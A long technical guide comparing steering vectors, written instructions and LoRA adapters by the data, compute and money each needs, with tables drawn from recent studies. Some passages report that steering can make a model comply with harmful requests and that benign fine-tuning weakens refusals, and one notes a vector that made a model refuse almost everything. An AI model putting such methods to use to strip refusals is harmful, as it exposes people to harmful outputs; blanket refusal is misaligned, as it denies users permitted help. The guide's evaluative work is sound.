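Pairs that agree more closely do not necessarily steer better. Braun tried seven ways of writing the pairs, some of which put an instruction for or against the behaviour in front of each question. With instructions and no answer letter at the end, 10 pairs gave a cosine above 0.95 with the 500-pair reference on most sets. Yet no way of writing the pairs clearly steered better than the others, and with each of them between 29% and 43% of the test questions moved the wrong way. The fast convergence probably occurred because every pair contained the same kind of contrast between instructions. If the differences agree because the texts are alike, their agreement doesn't show that the model represents the behaviour as a single direction.

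Braun's evidence comes only from multiple-choice questions put to one 2023 model, and the link between agreement and steering is a correlation. A reversed score gap also doesn't necessarily change the model's answer. But the argument about averages doesn't depend on the model, and an operator who sees many reversals should take them seriously.

### Methods that learn when to steer

If different inputs need different amounts of steering, a method can learn to vary the strength. A-PSR, one of the methods from *Steer Like the LLM*, trains a direction together with a gate, a small function that sets the steering strength for each token based on that token's activations. The gate has to be learned from examples, and estimating a function generally takes more data than estimating an average.

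Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested this as part of a comparison of 23 methods on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The task was to work a given concept into answers to ordinary requests. For each concept, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 72 pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without, giving 144 labelled answers. The researchers then rebuilt every control from 6, 12, 36 and 72 labelled answers and measured how much of the full gain remained, using 50 concepts with 10 test prompts each. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on concept, relevance and fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades.

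DiffMean and HyperSteer achieved a relatively large part of their full gain with only a few examples. DiffMean is the difference of averages described above, and HyperSteer is a network that produces a vector from a written description of the concept. HyperSteer has already learned from many other concepts, so its few examples per concept understate the data behind it. A-PSR, LoRA, ReFT-r1 (a single trained direction) and FLAS (a shared network that moves the activations in several small steps) needed more examples to get near their full gains. More examples did not always help, and some gains fell before rising again.

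But keeping most of an effect is of little use if the effect is small. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues built each control from 24 labelled answers, the equivalent of 12 pairs, and averaged the results over five random selections. The table shows how much each method raised the overall score, which has a maximum of 2. The last column comes from a different test with other prompts, so only large differences between it and the column beside it are meaningful.

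| Method | 24 answers, 2B model | 24 answers, 9B model | All 144 answers, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| HyperSteer | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| FLAS | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| A-PSR | 0.63 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| Written instruction, no examples | 0.79 | 1.06 | 1.03 |

A-PSR needs more data than DiffMean to reach its best performance, but with 24 answers it already did far better than DiffMean did with all 144. It may do so well with few examples because it also learns from a written instruction for each concept. FLAS and LoRA on the larger model fit the usual expectation better, since they gained little from 24 answers and a lot from the full set. Needing the least data is therefore not enough reason for a team with a dozen pairs to choose DiffMean, which did worse on this task than a written instruction,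 which needs no pairs.

The test has some weaknesses. For the curves from 6 to 144 answers, Yang and colleagues drew only one set of examples at each size. They also kept the steering strength that worked best with the full data, which may put the smaller sets at a disadvantage. Both models date from 2024 and belong to the same family. Getting a concept into an answer where it may not belong is also an odd task for most products.

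### The prompts for choosing and testing

Published pair counts usually leave out the examples used in steps 4 and 5, which can outnumber the pairs. Trying five strengths at each of the reference model's 32 layers makes 160 settings. On a small set of prompts, the top setting's score will be partly due to luck, so the team needs new prompts to measure how well that setting works.

The number of fresh prompts depends on the precision the team wants. If steering backfires on 30% of inputs, an estimate from 50 prompts will typically fall between 17% and 43%. With 300 prompts, it will typically be within about 5 points of the true rate, and with Braun's 500, within about 4. A reasonable plan might use 100 pairs to build the vector, 100 prompts to choose the settings and 300 for the final test, so the pairs would be only a fifth of the items.

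Test prompts take less work to prepare than pairs. A pair needs two written answers that differ in the behaviour and little else, whereas a test prompt needs only a way to grade the model's output. A team with a running product can take prompts from its logs, and these match real traffic better than invented ones.

Nguyen and colleagues kept the search small by choosing the layer without steering. They computed a direction at every layer from some of their continuations, then picked the layer whose direction best separated finished from unfinished continuations in the rest. They needed steered answers only to choose the strength, and graded those answers on a separate set of problems. The best strength varied from 0.5 to 2 between models and levels of pruning, so a team can't simply copy it from another model.

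### Signs of too little data

A vector built from too few pairs depends on which pairs were chosen. Braun found that the variation among vectors built from 5 to 30 randomly chosen pairs hid the differences between ways of writing the pairs. In the 24-answer test by Yang and colleagues, DiffMean's average gain on the smaller model was 0.03, but the gain typically varied by 0.04 from one selection of examples to another. A team that built only one vector could have concluded that steering worked or that it did harm, depending on the examples it used.

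A team can check for this without any new data. It splits its pairs at random into two halves of m pairs each, computes a vector from each half and takes the cosine c between the two. By the same reasoning as before, c is about 1/(1 + ρ/m), which gives

ρ ≈ m(1/c − 1)

Suppose a team has 100 pairs and its two halves give vectors with a cosine of 0.85. Then ρ is about 8.8, and the vector from all 100 pairs has a cosine of about 0.96 with the true direction. More pairs would improve it very little. If the cosine had been 0.4, ρ would be 75, and the vector from all 100 pairs would reach only about 0.76. (One split can mislead, so it is better to average over several.)

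When steering has the opposite effect on some inputs, the result is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a noisy vector or a behaviour that has no single direction. Comparing vectors computed from two halves of the pairs helps to tell these causes apart. If the vectors differ a lot, the team should collect more pairs, and more varied ones, before judging the method. If they are very similar and steering still backfires on a fifth of the test prompts, more pairs of the same kind won't help, and the team should try a gated method, an adapter or a prompt.

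## How many examples prompts and fine-tuned adapters need

A written instruction needs no examples, a few-shot prompt usually needs a few to several dozen, and an adapter can need from ten to tens of thousands. For adapters, the number depends mostly on whether the model can already do the task.

### Written instructions and their test cases

An instruction such as "Answer in two sentences and avoid jargon" takes no data to write, and such instructions often beat methods that use hundreds of examples. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (the same study as *What Can We Actually Steer?*), Bas and Novak (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B one-line instructions beginning "You are" and compared them with steering vectors built from 200 examples per behaviour. Steering did badly on public figures and also lost on personas such as pirates and vegans, scoring 67.1 out of 100 against 88.7 for the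 instructions. It did about as well as the instructions only on traits such as personality. Bas and Novak think this is because a vector can strengthen a disposition the model already has but struggles to add knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life.

Tuning an instruction does take data, because the operator has to test whether a new wording is better than the old one. Suppose the old wording succeeds on 80 of 100 test prompts and the new one on 86 of another 100. The 6-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 400 prompts for each wording, the standard error falls to about 2.7 points. The operator usually needs fewer prompts when testing both wordings on the same ones, because the comparison then depends only on the prompts where one wording succeeds and the other fails. An operator who tries many wordings needs fresh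 prompts for the final test, as with steering settings.

### How behaviour changes with the number of examples in a prompt

When a few-shot prompt demonstrates an unusual behaviour, the first examples often have little effect, the next ones have a large effect, and later ones add little. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) explains this S-shaped curve with a formula that also covers steering.

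They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements, and put between 0 and 128 earlier questions in the prompt, each with the answer that a certain persona would give. The five personas, among them a psychopath and a moral nihilist, were ones the model rarely adopts by default. At the same time, Bigelow and colleagues added a steering vector for the persona at different strengths. If p is the probability that the model answers as the persona would, N the number of examples and α the steering strength, their formula is

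log(p/(1 − p)) = b + aα + γNᵏ

The number b measures how likely the persona is before any examples or steering, and is very negative for a rare persona. In Bayesian reasoning, each example adds evidence for the persona to the log odds on the left. Later examples add less evidence than earlier ones. If the nth example adds evidence in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹, with k between 0 and 1, N examples together add about γNᵏ. Steering adds aα whatever the prompt contains, so it works like changing the starting odds.

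Setting the left side to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

N* = (−(b + aα)/γ)^(1/k)

The table works this out for made-up but plausible values: b = −4, γ = 1 and k = 0.5.

| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without steering | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.9% |
| Probability when steering adds 2 to the log odds | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

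In this illustration, moderate steering cuts the crossover from 16 examples to 4. An operator who can steer could therefore use a weak vector to shorten a prompt, without the loss of coherence that comes with strong steering. A quick trial can mislead, because two examples would raise the probability only from 2% to 7%. A test on 50 prompts could easily miss that increase, and the operator might conclude that examples don't work. Going from 64 to 128 examples adds 2 percentage points and, if each example is 60 tokens long, takes up about 500 MB more KV cache on the reference model.

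Bigelow and colleagues estimated the formula's four constants separately for each persona, then used it to predict the model's behaviour at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and measured behaviour averaged 0.98, and was about the same for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The formula fails beyond a certain steering strength, where the model's answers move towards chance.

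Bigelow and colleagues chose personas for which they expected the behaviour to level off before 128 examples, so other behaviours may not level off by then. The model needed substantially more examples for a task in which the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" had swapped meanings. The number also depends on model size, and Llama 3.1 70B began to match the personas after just a few examples. These results all concern short answers from a fixed list, so for longer answers it is safer to test 0, 4, 16 and 64 examples on the same prompts than to rely on the formula.

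### Teaching a style and teaching a skill

Fine-tuning can bring out something the model already does under the right prompt, or teach it something it can't yet do. Bringing out an existing ability can take very few examples. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, trained LoRA adapters on ten completions per task. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at solving school maths problems step by step rose from 24% to 80%. A prompt describing the task reached 88% with no training, so the model could already do the arithmetic. The adapter had to learn only when to write out the steps, whereas ten solutions would be too few to teach arithmetic to a model that lacked it.

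Styles and habits typically take somewhat more examples. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025), who work at the company Restack, wanted answers that sound natural when spoken aloud. They found that an adapter for Llama 3.2 1B, trained on 100 generated samples, beat a system prompt. A 1-billion-parameter model follows instructions less well than a larger one, so the prompt was a fairly weak baseline.

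Other researchers use more data without showing that they need it. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) trains each behaviour, such as a preference for owls, on 1,000 question–answer pairs. To make reasoning models less sycophantic, *MONICA* (2025) uses 2,000 preference pairs for its LoRA baseline, each with a better and a worse answer. Its steering baseline uses 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative samples, although most steering vectors stabilise at 50 to 150 pairs. For a style or a refusal habit, a reasonable range is about ten to a couple of thousand examples, and 100 is a sensible first try.

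Teaching a model a skill can take tens of thousands of examples. In *Practical LoRA Research* (2025), Baseten, a vendor that hosts and trains models for customers, taught Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes. Another model judged each note on five pass-or-fail criteria. After 1,000 examples, the notes passed fewer than two of the five on average, with either full fine-tuning or LoRA. The score then rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples, and was still rising at 30,000.

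Before collecting training data, an operator can estimate how much the model needs by writing the best prompt possible, with a few worked examples, and sampling several answers. If some are good, the model probably has the ability and needs only a small dataset to use it consistently. If none are, the operator should plan to collect thousands of examples or choose a stronger model.

### When the data exceed the adapter's capacity

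LoRA trains less than 1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, but it doesn't need fewer examples. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compares the two methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using an instruction dataset and a reasoning dataset, with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did, as long as the adapters were applied to the right layers and had enough capacity for the data.

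Early LoRA experiments used adapters only on the attention matrices, and many teams did the same. Thinking Machines found that models with only these adapters learn more slowly, even from small datasets, and that a higher rank doesn't make up for it. On Llama 3.1 8B, adapters on the attention matrices at rank 256 did worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices at rank 128, although both had about 250 million parameters. Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones didn't improve results further.

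Another common mistake is to train a LoRA adapter at the learning rate used for full fine-tuning. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps fifteen times in runs of under 100 steps. Small datasets make for short runs. For example, three passes over 100 examples in batches of eight take about 38 steps. At the full fine-tuning rate, the adapter will barely change, and the team may wrongly conclude that it needs more examples. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, but both did best with small ones.

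Under the rough capacity rule in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, an adapter should have at least as many parameters as the training answers have tokens, not counting prompt tokens. The table applies this rule to the reference model, with adapters on every layer matrix.

| Rank | Adapter parameters | Examples with 200-token answers | Examples with 1,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 million | 13,000 | 2,600 |
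| 4 | 10.5 million | 52,000 | 10,500 |
| 16 | 42 million | 210,000 | 42,000 |
| 32 | 84 million | 420,000 | 84,000 |

An adapter that runs out of capacity keeps learning, but it gains less from each further example than a larger adapter would. Baseten's engineers saw this with clinical notes. After 30,000 examples, ranks 1 and 4 had fallen behind full fine-tuning, while rank 8 and above kept up. If each note was about 1,000 tokens long, as Baseten says at one point, the data had 30 million answer tokens and the rule would have given rank 15 for this smaller model, about twice what was needed. But Baseten's own capacity estimate assumes only about 200 tokens per example, and with that figure rank 4 would have satisfied the rule, even though it fell behind. A team with a few thousand examples can use rank 16 without doing this calculation.

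Reinforcement learning needs problems and a reliable way to grade answers, but no written answers, because the model makes its own attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well. Each attempt yields roughly one bit of information, namely whether it succeeded. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, a rank-1 adapter did as well as full fine-tuning when trained on 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each, or about 320,000 bits.

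### Experiments that give the methods the same examples

An operator would want to know how prompting, steering and fine-tuning compare when given the same small set of examples. An early attempt at this comparison led to a dispute. A 2024 paper introducing contrastive activation addition, which adds the difference of averages described in the previous section, reported that the method beat both few-shot prompting and fine-tuning at making Llama 2 more or less sycophantic. The same multiple-choice questions were used to build the vectors and train the models, and open-ended answers were then judged.

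One critic replied that fine-tuning had basically removed the sycophancy and that steering added nothing measurable. The researchers answered that each method had cut sycophancy to about zero by itself, so the test left no room for an added effect. The only evidence that the two methods' effects add up came from making the models more sycophantic. The few-shot comparison was also weak, because the examples showed ordinary answers that happened not to flatter the user, and they seemed to make one model more sycophantic. A member of the team agreed that better prompts would have made the results easier to interpret. Such comparisons depend heavily on using a hard enough test and putting equal effort into every method.

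Hsu and colleagues compared the methods more carefully, on 11 tasks and four models. LoRA received ten completions per task. The steering methods received the same ten plus 50 to 200 prompts labelled for whether the concept was present. One steering method used a fixed strength, while the other, CLAS, learned to set the strength at each token from the activations. The prompting baseline used a description of the task. The table shows scores for six tasks on Llama 3.1 8B. Each score comes from 50 test prompts, so gaps of less than about 10 points mean little.

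| Task | No description | Prompt describing the task | Fixed-strength steering | CLAS | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step maths | 24 | 88 | 54 | 92 | 80 |
| Positive sentiment | 11 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 94 |
| Translation into Chinese or French | 9 | 97 | 53 | 80 | 97 |
| Personal summaries | 33 | 62 | 89 | 68 | 71 |
| Refusing toxic requests | 30 | 44 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 8 | 8 | 66 | 84 | 1 |

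The prompt used no examples and did about as well as any other method on the first three tasks. It was much worse at getting the model to refuse toxic requests, so collecting ten examples is well worth it for that behaviour.

Hsu and colleagues conclude that CLAS has its largest advantage over LoRA when there are few completions to train on. In that setting, CLAS averaged 83.6 over all 11 tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, and LoRA averaged 75.5. But almost the whole gap came from one task, in the last row of their table. Without it, CLAS scored 83.5 and LoRA 82.9. On Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, CLAS was still 7 to 10 points ahead without that task, and on the smallest model LoRA was ahead. With 100 completions, LoRA matched or beat CLAS on the two mid-sized models. With 450, LoRA scored lower than with 100 on all four models, perhaps because Hsu and colleagues used the same training settings for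 every number of completions.

*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) found a clearer advantage for steering when the same examples were used to build steering vectors or train a rank-16 adapter for truthfulness. Steering worked better at every dataset size, and the adapted model's general abilities declined as the number of examples grew. But the adapter was applied only to attention matrices, a placement that Thinking Machines found to learn poorly. In *Steer2Edit* (2026), full fine-tuning on the small set of examples used to find a steering vector shortened the model's reasoning, with about the same loss of accuracy as steering. Rank-1 LoRA did almost nothing there, although it worked well for Hsu and colleagues.

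With ten or twenty examples, whether steering or LoRA works better depends on the task and on how well each method is set up. With about 100 examples, lack of data is no longer a good reason to prefer steering.

### Signs that the examples taught the wrong thing

An adapter can learn the form of its examples instead of the behaviour. In the sycophancy experiment, the fine-tuned models chose the trained answer on more than 95% of new multiple-choice questions, but the training carried over less well to open-ended answers. Tests should therefore use the format users will see and phrasings that don't occur in the training data. Instructions left in the examples cause a similar problem. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) removes phrases such as "Pretend that you are angry" before training, so that the adapter learns the style and not a response to those phrases.

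A model may copy details from the examples in a few-shot prompt. If all three examples in a support prompt apologise for a late parcel, the model may give the same apology to someone asking about a password. A simple check is to search the answers for names, numbers and runs of eight or more words that occur in the examples but not in the user's message. Copying is less likely when the examples differ in everything except the wanted behaviour.

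Unwanted changes on other tasks are harder to notice, because a test of the new behaviour won't reveal them. When Hsu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on ten refusals of toxic requests, LoRA lowered its score by 79 points on the sentiment task and 60 on translation. Over all 11 tasks, the average fell by 22 points with LoRA, 12 with fixed-strength steering and 8 with CLAS. Steering can also do severe damage. In *Don't Lose Focus*, a plain steering method for truthfulness cut the average on four ability tests from 59.6 to 26.6. A corrected version kept it at 55.5, but used 4,000 additional texts, without labels, to work out which parts of the vector to remove. (Beyond about 1,000 texts, the abilities hardly improved.)

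Even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers seven chat models, each trained three times on each dataset. Training LoRA adapters on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers, weakened refusal in all 21 runs and raised the share of harmful requests the models complied with by a median of 22 points. Single-task datasets mostly had little effect, and full fine-tuning weakened refusal more than LoRA did. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed the compliance rate by up to 26 points, so a team has to test the exact adapter it will deploy, even if an earlier one trained on the same data passed.

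### What the data cost

Hsu and colleagues point out that a labelled prompt is much cheaper than a written completion. The estimates below assume that a worker costs $40 an hour and takes 15 minutes to write an answer ($10), two minutes to check a generated one ($1.33) or 15 seconds to label a prompt ($0.17). They also assume that generating an answer takes 500 input tokens at $1 per million and 300 output tokens at $5 per million, for a total of $0.002.

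| Data for | Amount | Written by hand | Generated, then checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | 16 examples | $160 | $20 |
| Steering vector | 100 pairs (200 answers) | $2,000 | $270 |
| Adapter for a style | 100 to 1,000 examples | $1,000 to $10,000 | $130 to $1,300 |
| Adapter for a skill | 10,000 examples | $100,000 | $13,000 |

Labelling 200 prompts for a vector, the number used in most of Hsu and colleagues' tasks, would cost about $33. Every method also needs test prompts, which cost about the same for each.

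Generating a thousand answers costs $2, or $10 if a filter rejects four out of five, so nearly all the money goes on checking. A team can save most of the checking cost by checking a random tenth of the answers and fixing the generation prompt whenever it finds a recurring error. This works for tone, which a strong model can produce on request. For a skill such as writing clinical notes, a checker may need medical training and far more than two minutes per note, and the adapter learns any errors the checker misses.

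Scores on such tasks tend to rise with the logarithm of the dataset size, so each equal gain costs more than the last. At $1.33 an example, going from 1,000 to 3,000 examples costs about $2,700, while going from 3,000 to 9,000 costs about $8,000 for the same improvement. A team can train on its first 300 examples, then on its first 1,000, and use the rise in score to judge whether tripling the dataset again is worth the money.

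## The compute needed to derive each control

On the reference model, computing a steering vector from contrastive pairs takes a few seconds of GPU time and costs less than a cent. Training a LoRA adapter takes a few minutes and costs about ten cents. Testing usually costs more than either, especially the search for a good layer and steering strength. Steering becomes much more expensive than LoRA only when somebody trains the vector inefficiently or has to build a sparse autoencoder.

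### Operations per token

A forward pass, the computation that turns text into predictions, takes about 2N operations per token for a model with N weights.

Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. Take one weight matrix W, which turns an input x into an output y = Wx. When the backward pass reaches this matrix, the program already has g, a list of how much the training error would rise if each number in y rose slightly. It then does two multiplications:

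- Wᵀg gives the same kind of list for x, which the program needs for the layers below.
- gxᵀ gives the change in error for each weight in W, which the program needs to update W.

Each multiplication takes two operations per weight. With the forward pass, full fine-tuning comes to 6N operations per token.

LoRA freezes W, so the program can skip gxᵀ. It still has to compute Wᵀg, because computing gradients for the adapters in earlier layers requires backpropagating through the frozen weights. That leaves 4N operations, plus less than 1% for the adapter at rank 16. LoRA saves only a third of the arithmetic, even though it trains so few weights.

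The saving in memory is much larger. With Adam, the usual training algorithm, full fine-tuning typically stores about 16 bytes per trained weight: two copies of the weight at different precisions, its gradient and two running averages. The reference model would need 128 GB, more than the 80 GB on an H100. LoRA needs 16 GB for the frozen weights and about 0.7 GB for a rank-16 adapter. Both methods also need memory for activations. Many training programs reduce this by discarding activations and recomputing them during the backward pass, which adds another 2N operations per token.

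The estimates below assume 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the H100's maximum, and the same $3 hourly rent as before. They leave out attention over earlier tokens, which would add about 1% or less for texts of up to 500 tokens.

| Job on the reference model | Tokens | Rule | GPU time | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the activations of 250 pairs | 100,000 | 2N | 4 seconds | $0.003 |
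| Train a LoRA adapter on 1,000 examples | 1.5 million | 4N | 2 minutes | $0.10 |
| Try 80 combinations of layer and strength | 1.6 million generated | 2N, limited by memory reads | 2 minutes to 2 hours | $0.10 to $6.40, plus $5 for grading |
| Train a sparse autoencoder for one layer | 4 billion | 2N for the model, 6 per autoencoder weight | 53 hours | $160 |

### Averaging activations

The 250 pairs contain 500 texts of 200 tokens each, or 100,000 tokens. At 16 billion operations per token, processing them takes 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 4 seconds. One pass over the texts is enough, because the software can save the activations at all 32 layers as it goes. Saving one token's activations per text takes only 131 MB. If the operator already knows which layer to use, the software can skip the layers above it.

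Real runs are slower, as the timings for AUSteer show. This method selects up to 100 individual activation values that are consistently higher or consistently lower in the good text of each pair than in the bad one, and scales them while the model runs. Like averaging, it needs only forward passes over the pairs. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) processed 6,700 pairs with Gemma 2 9B on an H100 in 14 minutes and 41 seconds. That is about 66 milliseconds per text, so 250 pairs would take 33 seconds instead of 4. They ran one text at a time, which uses a GPU inefficiently when the texts are short.

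GPU time grows with model size roughly as the 2N rule predicts. On a compressed 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B, Feng and colleagues needed about 15 minutes for 1,000 pairs, or 450 milliseconds per text. That is seven times as long as on Gemma, for a model with almost eight times as many weights. The texts differed, so the agreement is partly luck. Even for a 70-billion-parameter model, GPU time is no reason to use fewer pairs.

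### Training a LoRA adapter

A thousand examples of 500 tokens, processed three times, make 1.5 million tokens. At 4N operations per token, this takes 2 minutes on an H100. Full fine-tuning would take the equivalent of 3 minutes of H100 time, split across at least two GPUs because it needs more memory than one has.

A hosted service charges more for the same work. According to Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, training Qwen3-8B on Tinker costs $0.44 per million tokens, so this run of 1.5 million tokens would cost $0.66. (Tinker retired Llama 3.1 8B in June.) The same run would cost $10 on the much larger Qwen3.5-397B and $48 on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion weights.

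Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. For these models, N in the rules is the number of weights used per token. This is why GPT-OSS-20B, which uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion weights per token, costs slightly less to train than Qwen3-8B. But the price of training doesn't depend only on the amount of arithmetic. Qwen3.5-9B is barely larger than Qwen3-8B but costs more than three times as much to train.

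*Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) compares Tinker with a rented GPU. Huynh writes for Beam, which rents out GPUs, and uses Beam's price of $1.30 an hour for an A100, an older chip than the H100. At 14 million training tokens an hour for an 8-billion-parameter model, the GPU costs about $0.09 per million tokens. That speed is plausible because, by the 4N rule, it requires about 40% of the A100's maximum arithmetic speed, the same share used for the H100 in the estimates here. At that share and $3 an hour, an H100 would cost about $0.07 per million tokens.

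Tinker is therefore five to seven times as expensive as a rented GPU that trains continuously. But operators also pay for a rented GPU while they fix a bug or load data, whereas Tinker charges only for the tokens it processes. Huynh puts the point at which renting becomes cheaper at 40–50% utilisation, the share of rented time the GPU spends training. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the article's own prices imply a threshold of about 21%. For a first run of a few minutes, the price difference is too small to matter, and Tinker saves the operator from setting up the training software.

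The training data cost far more than the training. By the earlier estimates, generating and checking 1,000 examples costs $1,300, about 2,000 times Tinker's fee for training on them. For a skill that needs 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, three training passes on Tinker would cost $13, and the examples would cost $13,000 even if checking each one still took only two minutes.

The 4N rule also helps to detect a badly set up run. An H100 should process about 12,500 training tokens a second on the reference model. If it processes only 1,000, the batches may be too small, or they may consist mostly of padding. Simple training programs pad every example in a batch to the length of the longest, so one example of 4,000 tokens among seven of 500 makes the GPU process 32,000 tokens to train on 7,500.

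### Searching for the layer and strength

A steering vector is of little use until the operator has chosen which layer to add it to and how strongly. Ten layers and eight strengths make 80 combinations. Testing each on 100 prompts with 200-token answers means generating 8,000 answers, or 1.6 million tokens, 16 times as many as the 250 pairs contained.

The time depends mostly on how many answers the server generates at once. If it generates all 100 answers for a combination at once, each decode step reads the 16 GB of weights and about 3 GB of KV cache, which takes 5.6 milliseconds. The 80 combinations then take about a minute and a half, plus half a minute to process prompts of 100 tokens. If the server generates one answer at a time, the same work takes at least 2.1 hours, because it reads all the weights for every token.

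Research code is often slower still. *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 40 milliseconds per token for three steering methods on an A800, a variant of the A100. At that speed, generating 1.6 million tokens one after another would take about 18 hours, so an operator whose search runs overnight should check the batch size before renting more GPUs.

Grading the answers also costs money. If another model reads 500 tokens (the question, the answer and the grading instructions) and writes 20, each grade costs $0.0006 at the earlier prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. The 8,000 grades then cost $4.80, about 1,400 times the cost of computing the vector. Grading behaviour, relevance and fluency separately, as in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, could triple the grading cost.

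LoRA also needs a search, but usually a smaller one. Eight training runs, covering four learning rates and two ranks, for example, would take 16 minutes and cost $0.80. Grading 100 answers from each would add $0.48. The total of $1.28 is about a quarter of the cost of the steering search, because LoRA has only a tenth as many settings to test, although each needs a training run. Steering can therefore easily cost more to tune than LoRA, even though it costs less to derive.

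An operator can shrink the steering search considerably by choosing the layer from the stored activations, as Nguyen and colleagues did, and generating answers only to choose the strength. With eight strengths, grading then costs $0.48, the same as for LoRA. The operator can also search with fewer prompts. Feng and colleagues compared a full search for AUSteer's two settings with a quick one on 100 examples. On Llama 2 7B, average accuracy over five tasks was 61.34% after the full search and 61.03% after the quick one, up from 56.01% without steering. The quick search took about 5 minutes for a task with short answers. That was probably still longer than the forward passes over the task's 1,000 pairs, which took a little over 2 minutes at their average speed.

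### Predicting the result from the first few tokens

SteerBoost, a program described in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), rejects bad steering strengths without generating the whole answer. It generates up to six tokens with steering, then runs the unsteered model once over the same text. It compares the two sets of activations at several layers, for example by measuring how closely the difference between them aligns with the steering vector. A classifier made of decision trees uses these measurements to predict whether steering will be too weak, successful or so strong that the answer becomes incoherent.

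The classifier recognised at least 87% of the cases where steering was too strong, but misclassified 20% to 37% of successful attempts as weak. Fan and colleagues ranked the candidate strengths by their predicted chance of success and generated full answers for up to the top 20, stopping when one worked. This reached about 98% of the success rate of trying all 45 strengths, with about 11% of the generated tokens.

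A single operator would gain much less, because the classifier must first learn from labelled answers. For one model, with vectors made by averaging, the training set covered 150 concepts, 50 prompts and 45 strengths, or 337,500 answers. Saving 89% of an 8,000-answer search avoids about 7,100 answers, so if the classifier needed that much training data, it would take about 47 searches to save as many answers as the training used. The method also chooses a separate strength for each prompt, whereas most operators want one strength for all their traffic. The three models tested were small, with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters.

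Most of the saving in tokens doesn't require a classifier. By the same figures, trying the strengths in ascending order and stopping at the first success used about 28% of the tokens of a full search. But the operator has to know roughly where to start. For one of the two kinds of vector in the study, the strengths that worked differed between models by a factor of more than 20, so a range copied from another model may contain none that work.

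### Searching for a prompt automatically

An operator can also let a program search for a good system prompt. A language model proposes a wording, the program tests it on a set of prompts, and the program returns the score and some failed answers to the language model, which then proposes the next wording.

Suppose the program tries 50 wordings on 100 prompts each. Proposing the wordings costs about $0.18 if each takes 2,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens. Generating the 5,000 answers on a rented H100 takes about 3 minutes and costs $0.15, assuming a 500-token system prompt and no prompt caching. Grading them costs $3, for a total of about $3.30. On a hosted model with the same token prices as the grader, generating the answers would cost about $8, bringing the total to about $11.

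An automatic prompt search costs about as much as a search for steering settings because both consist mainly of generating and grading answers. But an operator can write a first prompt in a few minutes and stop there if it works, while a steering vector always needs at least a small search. The case for steering over prompting therefore has to rest on quality or the cost of each request, not on the compute needed to derive the control.

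### Vectors learned by gradient

Averaging needs no backward pass, but some methods train the vector as if it were a weight, adjusting it step by step to improve the model's answers. Although the vector has only 4,096 numbers, this takes almost as much compute per token as LoRA training. For a vector at layer 16, training requires a full forward pass and a backward pass through the 16 layers above, or about 3N operations per token. On the same 1.5 million tokens, that would take 90 seconds, compared with 120 for LoRA.

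In practice, it can take far longer. Weng and colleagues timed four steering methods that involve learning on Llama 3 8B. The last two columns of the table come from their tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They show how often attempts to trick the model into harmful answers failed, and how often the model answered harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

| Method | What it learns | Training time | Attacks resisted | Harmless requests answered |
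|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | Nothing | None | 49% | 93% |
| BiPO | One vector for all requests | 8,951 seconds on four GPUs | 99% | 8% |
| TruthFlow | A vector for each request | 156 seconds | 83% | 66% |
| FineSteer | When to steer, and a vector for each request | 113 seconds | 98% | 91% |
| AlphaSteer | When to steer, with a fixed vector | 70 seconds | 91% | 88% |

BiPO is trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and the training requires gradients computed through the language model. It took almost 10 GPU-hours, about $13 at Huynh's A100 price. By the 3N rule, GPUs running at 40% of their maximum speed could process about 190 million tokens in that time, so the training either repeated its examples many times or left the GPUs idle for much of the run. The resulting vector made the model refuse almost everything and cut its accuracy on school maths problems from 87% to 16%,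 so the extra computation did not produce a better control.

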